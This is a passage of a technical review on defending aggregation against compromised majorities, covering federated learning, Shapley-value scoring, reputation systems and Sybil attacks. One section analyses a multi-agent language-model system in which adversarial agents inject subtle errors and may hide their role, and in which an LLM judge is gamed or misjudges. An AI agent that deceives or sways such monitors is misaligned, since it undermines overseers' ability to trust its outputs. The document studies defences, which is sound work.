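A moderate bias in the trusted images does little harm, but a strong one ruins the model even though four fifths of the clients are honest. If most trusted images show the digit 1, the server's update mainly improves the model's recognition of 1s. Honest updates that improve recognition of other digits may then get low scores, while a compromised update that helps with 1s and harms the rest can get a high one. The bias also makes the model more vulnerable to attack before it visibly worsens ordinary performance. At 80% bias, the error on digits was only 11% without an attack, so an engineer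 who tested the system only under those conditions might not notice the problem.

Agents can still be useful when the trusted set lacks some classes. When Shestakov and colleagues left half of the classes out of the trusted set, the model's final accuracy was 63.6%, far below the roughly 90% that the method reached with a complete set. But if the classes were equally common in the test, a model that recognised only the trusted half could have reached at most 50%, so it must have learned something about the other classes from the agents.

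In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the server poor data. For handwritten characters, the server had 900 images generated from a cursive computer font, with only one case of each letter, although the clients' data often had both. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from a different collection that contained no frogs. The data also differed from client to client. Half the attackers reversed their updates, and the other half trained on wrong labels.

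The method uses the check before and after a standard robust rule. The server first filters out the updates that seem least helpful on its own data, then takes the geometric median of the rest and limits its length. Finally, it trains the resulting model for a few steps on its own examples. The filter can restore the honest majority that the median needs. If six of ten clients are compromised and the filter removes five of them, four of the remaining five updates are honest.

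A strict filter throws out honest clients with unusual data, while a loose one lets attackers through. The last step has a similar trade-off, since too much training on the server's examples would fit the model to a computer font. Mai and colleagues report large gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients compromised. They call the method a heuristic and offer no convergence proof, so how far the server's data can differ from the clients' has to be determined by experiment.

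Bias in the trusted examples is accidental, but an attacker who can alter them controls the check itself. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand such an attack. They recommend that the service provider make the examples itself instead of collecting them from the internet, which is practical when 100 are enough. Google, for example, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for predicting the next word. This helps keep outsiders from tampering with the examples, but an insider could still alter them.

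## Weighting agents by marginal contribution

The outside checks described so far judge each agent's report separately, but some reports are useful only in combination with others. A hospital with many records of one rare disease may train a poor model alone but still improve a joint one. The server can allow for this by crediting each agent with its *marginal contribution*, the change in the group's measured performance when that agent joins or leaves. Agents don't report this number themselves, as they do with confidence. But the server needs a way to measure performance, and if that measure depends on the agents, a compromised majority can take the credit.

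### Leaving one agent out

Let v(S) be the performance of a group S, and let N be the full set of agents. The *leave-one-out* contribution of agent i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

Suppose the server asks the five thermometer agents whether the temperature is below 15 degrees, and the right answer is yes. Agents 1 and 2 are honest and say yes, and agents 3–5 are compromised and say no. The server scores each subset of the agents by its majority vote, giving +1 if the majority is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if the vote is tied or the subset is empty.

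The full panel votes 3–2 for the wrong answer and scores −1. Without agent 1 the vote is 3–1, which is still wrong, so agent 1's contribution is −1 − (−1) = 0. Without agent 3 the vote is tied, which scores 0, so agent 3's contribution is −1 − 0 = −1. The honest agents get 0 and the compromised ones get −1, which is enough to tell them apart, although the honest agents receive no credit for being right.

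The method fails when the attacker controls more votes than it needs. If agent 2 is also compromised, the panel votes 4–1 for the wrong answer, and removing any one agent doesn't change that answer, so every agent has a contribution of 0. Contributions are also 0 whenever either side, honest or compromised, leads by at least two votes.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, avoids this problem by testing each agent in groups of every size. Imagine that the agents join an empty panel one at a time. Agent i's contribution in that order is the change in the score when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average over all n! possible orders:

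φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)) ],

where π is an order and P_i(π) is the set of agents that join before i in that order.

With two honest agents and three compromised ones, an honest agent raises the score by 1 in two situations. If the panel is empty or tied, its vote makes the panel right. If the panel is wrong by one vote, its vote produces a tie. The chance of this depends on when the agent joins:

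| Honest agent joins | Panel that it must find | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | Empty | 1 |
| Second | One compromised agent | 3/4 |
| Third | One honest, one compromised | 1/2 |
| Fourth | One honest, two compromised | 3/4 |
| Fifth | None, since the vote is already 3–1 | 0 |

Each position is equally likely, so the honest agent's Shapley value is (1 + 3/4 + 1/2 + 3/4 + 0)/5 = 0.6. The Shapley values of all the agents add up to the score of the full panel minus that of the empty one, which here is −1. The two honest agents' values total 1.2, so the three compromised agents' values total −2.2, or about −0.73 each.

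With one honest agent and four compromised ones, the honest agent changes the score only if it joins first or second. Its Shapley value is 2/5 = 0.4, and each compromised agent's is (−1 − 0.4)/4 = −0.35. Leave-one-out gave all five agents a value of 0 in this case.

Shapley values have the right sign however large the compromised majority is. An honest vote never lowers a panel's score, and it raises the score from 0 to 1 whenever the honest agent joins first, which happens in 1/n of the orderings. The honest agent's Shapley value is therefore at least 1/n. By the same argument, a compromised agent that votes for the wrong answer has a value of at most −1/n. A server that gave zero weight to agents with negative values would count only the honest minority's votes in the next round.

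### Who decides whether a group did well

All of this assumes that the server knows the right answer. A server without an outside check might instead score each group by whether its majority agrees with the full panel's answer, since that is the best estimate it has.

If the panel is wrong, groups that answer correctly score −1 and groups that answer incorrectly score +1. All marginal contributions change sign, and so do their averages. The two honest agents get −0.6 each, and the three compromised agents get +0.73 each. Leave-one-out gives each honest agent 0 and each compromised agent +1.

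| Honest / compromised | Shapley values, scored by the truth | Shapley values, scored by the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 1 | +0.35 / −0.40 | +0.35 / −0.40 |
| 3 / 2 | +0.73 / −0.60 | +0.73 / −0.60 |
| 2 / 3 | +0.60 / −0.73 | −0.60 / +0.73 |
| 1 / 4 | +0.40 / −0.35 | −0.40 / +0.35 |

In the last column, the larger side always gets the credit. If three agents are on one side and two on the other, the server gives each of the three +0.73, whether or not they are honest. Computing scores for 32 different groups therefore provides no information beyond the result of the vote.

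The Shapley value is additive, so any error in the performance measure adds a corresponding error to the agents' scores. If the measured performance is the true performance v plus an error e, then agent i's score is φ_i(v + e) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(e). Averaging over more orderings of the agents reduces sampling noise but does not change φ_i(e).

For simple votes, a server that has the right answer can get the same signs with less computation by marking each vote right or wrong, which takes five comparisons. Marginal contributions are worth computing when agents' reports interact, as they do when a server combines gradients into one model.

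### Shapley values as a defence in federated learning

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses Shapley values to decide which clients' models to average. In each round, the server combines the models of different groups of clients and tests the accuracy of each combination. It uses these accuracies to compute each client's Shapley value, which it smooths over rounds. It then sorts the smoothed values, splits them into a high and a low group with as little variation within each group as possible, and averages only the models in the high group. The method doesn't require knowing how many clients are compromised.

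The test used handwritten digits and 20 clients, 4 to 10 of which were compromised and reversed the sign of their model's weights. Each client had examples of only three digits. Even with half of the clients compromised, accuracy was close to that of plain averaging without an attack. With that many compromised, MultiKrum stopped improving, whether or not it was given the number of attackers.

The test also shows an advantage of contribution scores over rules based on distance. When MultiKrum wasn't given the number of attackers, it did worse with 20% compromised than with 40%. In the 20% case, the attackers happened to hold about half of the examples of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The few honest clients that held the rest had models far from everyone else's, so MultiKrum never selected them. A contribution score can identify such clients because a group's accuracy improves when they join.

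It is less clear how well FedSV works when more than half of the clients are malicious. Otmani and colleagues say it remains robust, and one figure caption gives a malicious share of 55%, but that would be 11 of the 20 clients and the stated range ends at 10. The reported accuracy may also be somewhat too high. The server scores clients on "a set of test data", and the paper divides the images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with no separate validation set, so the experiments may have used the same test images to select clients and to measure accuracy. This probably matters little for an attack as crude as reversing every weight.

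The rule for splitting the clients adds a penalty λ for using two groups instead of one, so that the server drops nobody when the scores are similar. But λ is 0 in the experiments. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so under the rule as printed, the server excludes someone in every round, even when all the clients are honest.

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, keep their data sets apart. Their server holds 500 validation images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. It trains on them briefly in each round to get a reference update Δ_val, much as FLTrust does. But it then compares the reference with the average update Δ_S of each group S, and not only with individual updates. The group's score is

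v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖Δ_S − Δ_val‖² / ‖Δ_val‖²).

A group whose average update equals the reference scores 1. An empty group has an update of zero and scores 1/2, and a group whose average update is the negative of the reference scores 1/5.

If one honest client sends Δ_val and one compromised client sends −Δ_val, their average is zero and together they score 1/2. The honest client raises the score by 0.5 if it joins first (from 0.5 to 1) and by 0.3 if it joins second (from 0.2 to 0.5), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.4. The compromised client's is −0.4. More attackers of this kind wouldn't change the signs, because an honest update can only move the group's average towards the reference.

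The method, FedTSV, adds up these values over rounds and uses the total as the client's weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Kuznetsov and Wang tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 were compromised and trained on systematically wrong labels. The server drew ten clients at random in each round. With 50 compromised, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 37% of rounds.

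In both settings, FedTSV had the highest final accuracy of the four methods tested, and it gave the compromised clients zero weight. It also gave zero weight to many honest clients with unusual data, though others kept substantial weights. Leave-one-out, measured on validation performance, had the second-highest accuracy in the setting with 50 compromised clients and gave those clients small weights.

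A third method, the cosine-gradient Shapley value (CGSV), scores clients by how well their updates align with an average of the clients' updates. It gave several compromised clients substantial weight, one of them the largest of all, and gave many honest clients almost none. This happened when 20% of clients were compromised as well as when 50% were, so a compromised majority can't be the whole explanation. The clients' data varied so much that the average update was evidently a poor guide even when most clients were honest.

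These results support using validation data, but they don't establish how much the Shapley calculation adds, because neither paper tests a method that checks each client's update on its own against the same data.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) do include such a comparison in *SI-ChainFL*. They designed their method to forecast passenger numbers on high-speed railways, where a surge is rare and a client that has recorded one is valuable. With 90% of clients training on wrong labels, their method reached 90.2% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.3% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust, which scores each client separately, reached 81.3% and 56.1%. Results changed little when the validation set shrank from 10,000 examples to 500.

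The difference of about nine points may not come from the Shapley values, because the two methods differ in other ways. Some numbers are also hard to explain. On all four classification datasets, the method did better when 90% of clients flipped labels than when 50% did. When 90% of clients sent old updates, plain averaging got 1.27% on CIFAR-10, although random guessing would get about 10%.

SI-ChainFL has no central server. A committee of validators scores the clients and votes on which updates to accept. Attackers may control nine tenths of the clients, but compromised validators must hold less than a third of the voting power. The theory also assumes that a client's estimated score rises, on average, with its true contribution, which a compromised majority would try to prevent.

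Compromised clients may be able to break the weighting through the score itself, which rewards varied and clean data as well as accurate predictions. The raw data stay with the clients, which compute the summaries used in the diversity term and presumably also have to report the share of missing or faulty entries. A compromised client could misreport either. A performance measure can thus combine an outside check with the agents' own claims.

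### Cost and instability

Computing the exact Shapley value requires a score for every possible group of agents. Five agents form 32 groups, 20 form about a million, and 100 form about 10³⁰. Servers therefore sample some of the orders in which agents can join the group. Kuznetsov and Wang use 20 random orders of the ten clients in each round, so they test at most 200 groups. Otmani and colleagues pair each sampled order with its reverse. A client that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so the errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

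Sampling works less well when honest agents are rare. In a yes/no vote with one honest agent among 100, the honest agent affects the score only if it joins first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.02. With 20 sampled orders, there is a 67% chance that it never joins that early, in which case its estimated value is zero, the same as that of many compromised agents. With one honest agent among ten, that chance is about 1%.

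The scores also depend on how the server combines the updates. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) reports more than 20,000 training runs with three or five clients, none of them compromised. It computes Shapley values under eight aggregation rules and converts them into shares of a reward. Changing only the rule could move a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward.

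The paper also compares the shares with the amount of data each client held. Most rules came fairly close on average, but Krum did badly. In the worst setting, with three clients and very unequal amounts of data, the largest error in any client's share averaged 51 percentage points. This is probably because Krum returns a single client's update, so the other clients' data may not affect the result. A robust rule that protects the model can therefore distort the contribution scores a server computes.

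Geimer and colleagues don't name a separate validation set for the Shapley calculation. Their printed formula measures client k's contribution with F_k, which is also their symbol for that client's training objective. If this means clients are judged on their own data, the method would be unsafe with attackers present, though it did no harm in experiments without them.

*FedRandom* (2026) treats scores from different aggregation strategies as noisy samples of one underlying contribution and averages them. Averaging can make rewards more stable, but it can't correct an error that all the samples share, such as the error from measuring contributions against a compromised panel's own answer.

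Attackers can also target the scores directly. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) designed one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen client's score. Both are meant to leave the model's performance largely intact. Both worked in a range of settings, even though the server used a validation set and most clients were honest.

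Finally, a single measure can miss much of what an agent does. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, used test data to score clients by their contribution to the model's accuracy, its fairness between groups, its stability under random input noise, and its resistance to inputs designed to fool it. With 20 clients, the accuracy rankings had almost no correlation with the other three (always below 0.1 in absolute value). With four clients and unevenly distributed data from CIFAR-10, the correlation between accuracy and resistance to designed inputs was −0.39, so clients that helped more with one tended to help less with the other. The study included no attackers, but an attacker could exploit what a single measure misses, just as it could exploit gaps in the trusted data.

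### Credibility scores for a panel of language models

A panel of language models answers many questions in a row, so a server can carry contribution scores over from one question to the next. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, build a system of this kind and report that it tolerates a majority of adversarial agents. Every agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. For each question, the system does the following:

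1. The agents draft answers. In most versions they also exchange messages and may revise their answers.
2. A coordinator, a language model that the system trusts, combines the answers and takes the agents' credibility scores into account.
3. A judge, a stronger language model, gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1.
4. The system computes each agent's contribution score, CSc.
5. It updates each agent's credibility score, CrS, to CrS · (1 + η · CSc · r), where η sets the speed of learning.

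The method for step 4 depends on whether the agents communicate. If they don't, the system can compute Shapley values from the rewards that different groups of answers would earn. If they do, each group would have to hold its own conversation, which would take too much computation. The judge instead reads the record of the one conversation that took place and estimates how much each agent contributed. The agents never see these estimates, which makes the estimates harder to game. But the agents write the text the judge reads, so a persuasive compromised agent might still influence its own score.

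### A sign error in the update

As printed, when the update uses Shapley values and the panel fails, it wrongly lowers the scores of the honest agents and raises those of the compromised agents that caused the failure. Suppose the panel again has two honest and three compromised agents, with r = −1, η = 0.1 and credibility scores of 0.5. The honest agents have a CSc of +0.6, so their scores fall to 0.5 · (1 − 0.06) = 0.47. The compromised agents have a CSc of about −0.73, so their scores rise to about 0.54.

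This happens because the Shapley values already take the reward into account. A positive value means the agent improved the result, even if the result was bad overall, so multiplying by a negative r reverses the meaning. Dividing the Shapley values by their total would correct this. The total here is −1, so the honest agents would have −0.6 each and the compromised ones +0.73 each, which can be read as shares of the blame. With r = −1, the honest agents' scores would rise to 0.53 and the others' would fall to about 0.46.

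The paper doesn't state any such normalisation for Shapley values, in the main text or in the appendix. The appendix does show two worked examples with scores from the judge. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of credit after a success and of blame after a failure. But the changes in credibility don't follow the printed formula either. An agent with a share of 0.20 keeps its score, and one with a share of zero gains after a failure. The numbers fit

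CrS · (1 + η · (CSc − 1/5) · r)

with η close to 0.1. This version compares each of the five agents with an equal share. It works for the judge's scores, but subtracting 1/5 wouldn't correct the sign error with Shapley values. The software may well differ from the printed formula, since the version with Shapley values did improve results a little. It raised the share of fully correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points on three sets of mathematics questions.

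One worked example also shows how uneven the judge's assessments can be. The right answer was B, but the panel chose C. Agent 5's credibility stayed the same even though it answered C at every step, and Agent 3 lost about 2% of its credibility even though it answered B wherever the table records its answer.

### Three adversaries out of five

The main experiments used two faithful agents and three adversarial ones, all running the same small model, either Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). GPT-4o mini was the judge. The agents communicated either through six random links, redrawn for each question, or in a chain ordered by credibility. The table gives the range of results across models and layouts, and the change from the same coordinator without credibility scores.

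| Task | Accuracy with credibility scores | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 12–75.5% | +6 to +20 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics and statistics (MMLU-MS) | 21–52% | +6 to +25.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 8–65% | +5.5 to +15 |
| Open research questions | 52–90% | −7 to +51 |

The text describes the gains as 6 to 30 points for every model and task, but the table has a wider range and includes one loss. The largest gain was 51 points, to an accuracy of 52% with credibility scores, so accuracy without them must have been about 1%. The same model, on the same task but in a chain, reached 64% without credibility scores. The 51-point gain may therefore reflect an unusual failure of the comparison method more than the strength of the scores.

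Most of the other gains are substantial and in the same direction, so the scores appear to help the coordinator. It is less clear whether they overcome a compromised majority in the sense used here. A plain majority vote came second to the credibility system on the multiple-choice questions and first on the school mathematics problems. A majority vote shouldn't do well when three of five agents are working against it, so these three were evidently not working together very effectively.

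Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, and suggest that faithful agents may have persuaded them or that the adversaries were hiding their role after misleading others. The adversaries were ordinary models prompted to introduce subtle errors, and they became easier to influence over several rounds. Uncoordinated errors probably helped too, since two matching correct answers beat three different wrong ones.

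Ebrahimi and colleagues blame the contribution scores for the result on the school mathematics problems. The judge has to follow long chains of reasoning to decide what each agent contributed, and its mistakes can raise an adversary's credibility. A majority vote avoids these mistakes because it doesn't use a judge.

Another test varied the number of adversaries among the five agents from one to four. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed within 2 points of 31%, while the simpler methods fluctuated and never exceeded 24%. This accuracy was stable but low, since guessing among four options would give 25%. Four faithful agents and one adversary also did no better than one faithful agent and four adversaries, which is odd because more faithful agents should help if the credibility scores identify them. The small model's limited ability may have held accuracy down in every case.

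### When the judge is wrong

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than most of the attacks. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 panel's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points, which would leave 21.5%, or a share of the original 75.5%, which would leave about 35%. Either way, the loss is much larger than the 10.5 points that credibility scores had added. The weaker judge sometimes failed to follow the basic format of the task, for instance by returning two contribution scores for five agents.

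Even GPT-4o mini was not good enough to judge code. It received a reference solution and a set of test functions, but it often gave full reward to programs that didn't work. On 50 programming problems, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion. The panel with credibility scores was right 16% of the time when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random. The server could have run the tests itself, which would have been a far better check.

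A judge that can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones may also be able to answer the questions itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that giving the task directly to a stronger model might be more effective. They didn't compare the panel with GPT-4o mini working alone, so the experiments don't show whether the panel was worth having. A panel would make more sense if the server consulted the judge on only a few questions, but the published system calls it twice for every question.

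## Limiting damage from patient attackers and false identities

Even a perfect judge can score only what agents have already done. An attacker that first earns trust looks honest until it abuses that trust, so a server that rewards good records must also reward the attacker.

An attacker with a bad record can also re-register under one or many new names. How much it gains depends on how much the server trusts newcomers. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's vehicle network, where newcomers start with a trust score of 0.5, an attacker whose score has fallen to 0.05 gets ten times the influence by re-registering. Starting newcomers near zero removes most of this gain, but it also gives honest newcomers little influence.

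Since no server can recognise a patient attacker in advance, some researchers have settled for limiting the total harm that compromised agents can do, whatever share of the agents is honest.

### The Influence Limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed the Influence Limiter in 2007 for websites that recommend films, books or articles. They explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) that the system predicts whether one user, the target, will like an item. Other users rate the item one after another, and each rating changes the prediction. If the target later rates the item too, the system can use that rating as an outside check and calculate how much each earlier rating raised or lowered the error.

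Unlike a Shapley value, a rater's credit therefore depends on a single order, the one in which the ratings arrived.

The designer chooses two numbers: n, which in this method is the number of false identities the system should withstand, and c, the total harm it may suffer from them. The system then limits each rater's influence so that

(largest possible harm on the next item) ≤ (net help on all past items) + c/n.

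In a simple version, the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the target likes the item and 0 otherwise. The error is the distance between the two. The right-hand side of the inequality is the rater's allowance, R. If R is below 1, the system moves the prediction only a fraction R of the distance the rating would otherwise move it. A full move can raise the error by at most 1, so the limited move can raise it by at most R.

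If c = 1 and n = 1,000, every rater starts with R = 0.001. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 each time, and a rater correctly says that the target will like the item. A full move would cut the error by 0.5, so the limited move cuts it by 0.5R and the allowance grows to 1.5R. The allowance is 0.985 after 17 correct ratings and 1.478 after 18, which gives the rater full influence.

A patient attacker can do this and then start lying. Its first false rating raises the error by 0.5 and reduces its allowance to 0.978. The second raises the error by 0.489, and each later one does half as much harm as the one before. The total harm cannot exceed 1.478, and the attacker has already reduced the error by 1.477, so its net harm is at most 0.001, the allowance it started with.

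With n false identities, the net harm is at most n · c/n = c. Resnick and Sami call such a system *(n, c)-robust*. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of honest raters, so it holds even if almost everyone is compromised, under what they describe as mild technical assumptions about the attack.

Two tricks with multiple accounts also fail. If one account gives an accurate rating and a thousand others repeat it, they all share the credit for a single correction, because their combined credit equals the total fall in the error. If one account pushes the prediction the wrong way so that another can correct it, the first loses as much credit as the second gains by undoing the damage.

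Net harm can hide a serious error, though, because the rule lets an attacker offset one large error with many small corrections. If the large error concerns a dangerous medicine and the corrections concerned films, the sum is the wrong measure. A designer would have to know beforehand what is at stake in each item and weight it accordingly.

### What caution costs honest raters

A new rater's allowance takes time to grow, and while it is small the system ignores most of what a good rater knows. In the example, an honest rater needs 18 correct ratings to gain full influence if the system must withstand 1,000 false identities, and 35 if it must withstand a million. The wait grows with the logarithm of the number of false identities because each correct rating multiplies the allowance.

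Resnick and Sami proved that this holds in general. They measure the information in a rating by how much it improves the prediction, and show that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of each genuine rater's information in total across all the items that person rates. This loss is small for someone who rates thousands of items, but someone who rates only five may have almost no effect on the predictions.

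They also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. Any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who guess at random whether the target will like each item. Among 1,000 such accounts, about one will be right ten times in a row, and among a million, about one will be right twenty times. An expert who has been right ten times has the same record as the lucky guesser, so a system that must limit the guesser's influence has to limit the expert's too.

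If the number of false identities has no limit, neither does log(n/c), and the system would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute. Therefore, no useful recommender system can withstand unlimited false identities, whatever scoring rule it uses.

### Harm that the score misses

The Influence Limiter measures only the immediate change a rating makes to the prediction. Resnick and Sami call this measure *myopic* because it leaves out the rating's effect on predictions made after more ratings arrive.

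Recommender systems often learn which raters have similar tastes and which items appeal to the same people. Suppose an attacker's rating leaves the current prediction unchanged but makes two unrelated films look similar. When an honest rater later praises one of them, the system wrongly recommends the other. That rating caused the immediate change, so the honest rater gets the blame and the attacker keeps its allowance.

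Traders in a prediction market can try something similar by misleading other traders and profiting from their mistakes, but this is difficult. Resnick and Sami consider the threat greater in recommender systems, where an attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate how it will respond. The bound c covers only immediate harm, and they leave defending against delayed harm for future work.

Some harm may never reach the score at all. If false ratings make a good film look so bad that the target never watches it, the target never rates it, and the system has no outcome to compare with the prediction. (The same letter lists correcting for this kind of selection among the open problems.)

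### Deciding whom to deal with

The Influence Limiter works when one target can judge the same raters many times, but in a large online community, two people may meet only once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a method for this case that protects honest users even when most users are malicious.

The model has N users. In each round, two of them get a chance to interact, and they do so only if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and sees only their own. If either declines, both get zero.

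Let H be any group of users who follow the protocol. The benchmark, OPT(H), is what the group would have earned if its members had always interacted with each other and never with anyone else. Christiano proves that after T rounds

(expected total payoff of H) ≥ OPT(H) − O(ρ · (NT²)^(1/3)),

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The last term is the *regret*, the amount by which the group may fall short of the benchmark. It grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

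The guarantee holds for every group H at once, which is how the protocol gets around the argument that honest agents can't be identified from their reports. If two groups accuse each other, the protocol can let the members of each group deal with one another and keep the groups apart, without deciding which group is right. A server that must produce a single temperature can't do this.

Each honest user's own payoff is also an outside check, because a malicious user can't make an honest user report a profit after a loss.

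### The planner's trust matrix

A central planner keeps a table P with a row and a column for every user. The entry P_ab is the probability that users a and b will interact if they meet. All entries start at 1, so at first everyone trusts everyone. In each round the planner does the following:

1. It looks up P_ab for the two users who have met and lets them interact with that probability.
2. It collects the payoffs they report. In the basic version both should receive the same payoff, so if their reports differ, it records the worst possible payoff, −ρ.
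3. It uses a learning algorithm to calculate two numbers for each pair: C_ab, for how strongly to cut the pair's trust, and J_ab, for how strongly to join them.
4. It updates the table: P_ab ← P_ab − C_ab · P_ab + J_ab · (1 − P_ab).

If P_ab is 0.8, a cut of 0.25 lowers it to 0.6, and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85.

The learning algorithm treats users as members of possible groups, so an interaction between two people can change the trust between others they have never met. This is necessary because most pairs of users in a large community have never interacted.

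The proof considers an adjustment to the table that joins all members of H to each other and cuts them off from everyone else. If H were earning much less than the benchmark, this adjustment would have raised its payoff substantially. But the learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, and it changes the table slowly enough that no large improvement can remain available for long. So H can't be far below the benchmark. This argument works for any H, so the planner doesn't need to know which group is honest.

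The slow changes also make the regret grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The planner never cuts a pair off completely. With k = T/N rounds per user, every entry of P stays at or above about k^(−1/3) in the analysis, which is 10% for k = 1,000 and 1% for k = 1,000,000. Honest users therefore keep taking losses from occasional dealings with people who have always cheated them.

The guarantee limits a patient attacker in much the same way as the Influence Limiter does. If the attacker benefits honest users first, their payoff rises above the benchmark, and the guarantee allows the attacker to later take back that surplus plus at most the permitted regret. The theorem doesn't limit how suddenly the attacker can do this.

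### Eight million interactions

Christiano illustrates the protocol with favours. When Alice meets Bob, she can give up 1 to do him a favour that is worth either 0 or ρ to him, and 1 + ε on average. If Bob gets nothing, he usually can't tell whether Alice tried and was unlucky or never tried, and Alice can't tell whether Bob is lying when he says he got nothing.

If a share α of the users is honest and they know each other, each gains αεk on average over kN rounds by helping only one another. The protocol guarantees them

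αεk − O(ρ · k^(2/3)/α).

If we ignore the hidden constant, this is positive only when k > (ρ/(α²ε))³. For α = 0.1, ε = 1 and ρ = 2, the threshold is 200³, or about eight million interactions per user. At that point, each honest user's possible gain and the permitted loss are both 800,000.

These values are favourable to the protocol. With ε = 1 and ρ = 2, a real favour always brings exactly 2, so Bob knows at once if Alice has cheated him, although the bound does not use this fact. If favours worked only one time in ten and brought 20 when they did, the threshold would be eight billion.

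The honest share matters most, because it enters as α⁶. The next table keeps ε = 1 and ρ = 2 and again ignores constants. Its last column assumes a regret of order ρ√(NT), which Christiano thinks is probably achievable but has not proved.

| Honest share α | Interactions per user, proven bound | Interactions per user, conjectured bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 64 |
| 40% | about 2,000 | about 160 |
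| 20% | 125,000 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 40,000 |

The conference version of the paper, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), describes the protocol as reaching optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even with a supermajority of malicious users. The number is constant in that it doesn't grow with the size of the community. That is valuable in a community of a billion people, but a constant of eight million interactions is too large to help any of them. Actual performance may well be better than this worst case. The theorem establishes that honest minorities can protect themselves in principle, but not that this protocol would protect them within a human lifetime.

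No algorithm can avoid this loss entirely. Christiano proves that for every protocol there are payoffs and a group H for which the regret is at least of order ρ√(NT). In the proof, each interaction brings a random gain or loss, so no planner can expect a net gain. But k random gains and losses typically add up to a net gain or loss of about √k. In hindsight, there is therefore a group that would have done well by dealing only with its own members, though nobody could have identified it in advance. Honest users must together lose about ρ√k for each dishonest user to find out who is dishonest.

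The guarantee also depends on conditions that a real marketplace might not meet:

- Every user has a verifiable identity, everyone can broadcast messages, and all users share a source of random numbers. A trusted central party could provide all of this.
- Interactions happen one at a time, and each report arrives before the next interaction begins.
- Honest users report their true payoffs, even though some could gain by understating them.
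- The payoffs between two honest users are equal on average, or the users can pay each other to even them out, or only one side is a user and the other is something like a film or a shop.

For favours, where one person loses and the other benefits, the protocol adds a currency. Whoever gains more from an interaction transfers part of their balance to the other person. Manipulators could sabotage a simple currency by doing many favours, hoarding the money and leaving honest users unable to pay each other. In Christiano's version, the value of a balance is its logarithm, so a user who is almost out of money can still trade, using smaller and smaller amounts.

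The bound would be easy to exploit because T counts all interactions, including those between two malicious users, who can invent millions of dealings with each other. This raises the permitted regret without giving honest users any more chances to benefit. Christiano hopes for a better bound that would count only interactions involving an honest user.

### Why cheap names are hard to resist

Each extra dishonest user adds regret of order ρ · k^(2/3) over k rounds per user. If an attacker creates enough false identities to reduce the honest share from 50% to 5%, the threshold in the favour example rises from 512 interactions per user to 512 million. Christiano acknowledges that the bounds are not tight enough to discourage such an attack.

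John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave attacks that use false identities their usual name. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can practically always present more than one. A system could make every account solve a hard puzzle at the same time, but someone with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary user could still pass as a hundred people. Asking existing accounts to vouch for new ones doesn't help if the attacker already controls enough of the existing accounts.

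Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* reputation function can resist false identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the accounts are. Resisting false identities therefore takes more than the pattern of trust between users, even if honest people link mostly to each other.

Suppose Carol has the highest score in a network. An attacker registers a copy of every account, including Carol's, and reproduces every link among the copies. The two halves of the network now look the same, so a symmetric function must give the false Carol the same score as the real one. The attacker gets a top score without persuading any honest person to trust it. The compromised sensors in the fire-sensor example used the same method when they invented a complete and plausible history.

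### Starting from someone trusted

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some *asymmetric* functions can resist false identities. These measure trust from the viewpoint of a particular agent, for example by following paths of links from that agent. If the real Carol is the starting point, no path leads from her to the copied network, so all the copies score zero. The attacker must now get honest users to link to it. *Dependable Filtering* makes the same point about recommender systems, where an attack is limited by how many honest users the attacker has fooled into trusting it, not by how many identities it has.

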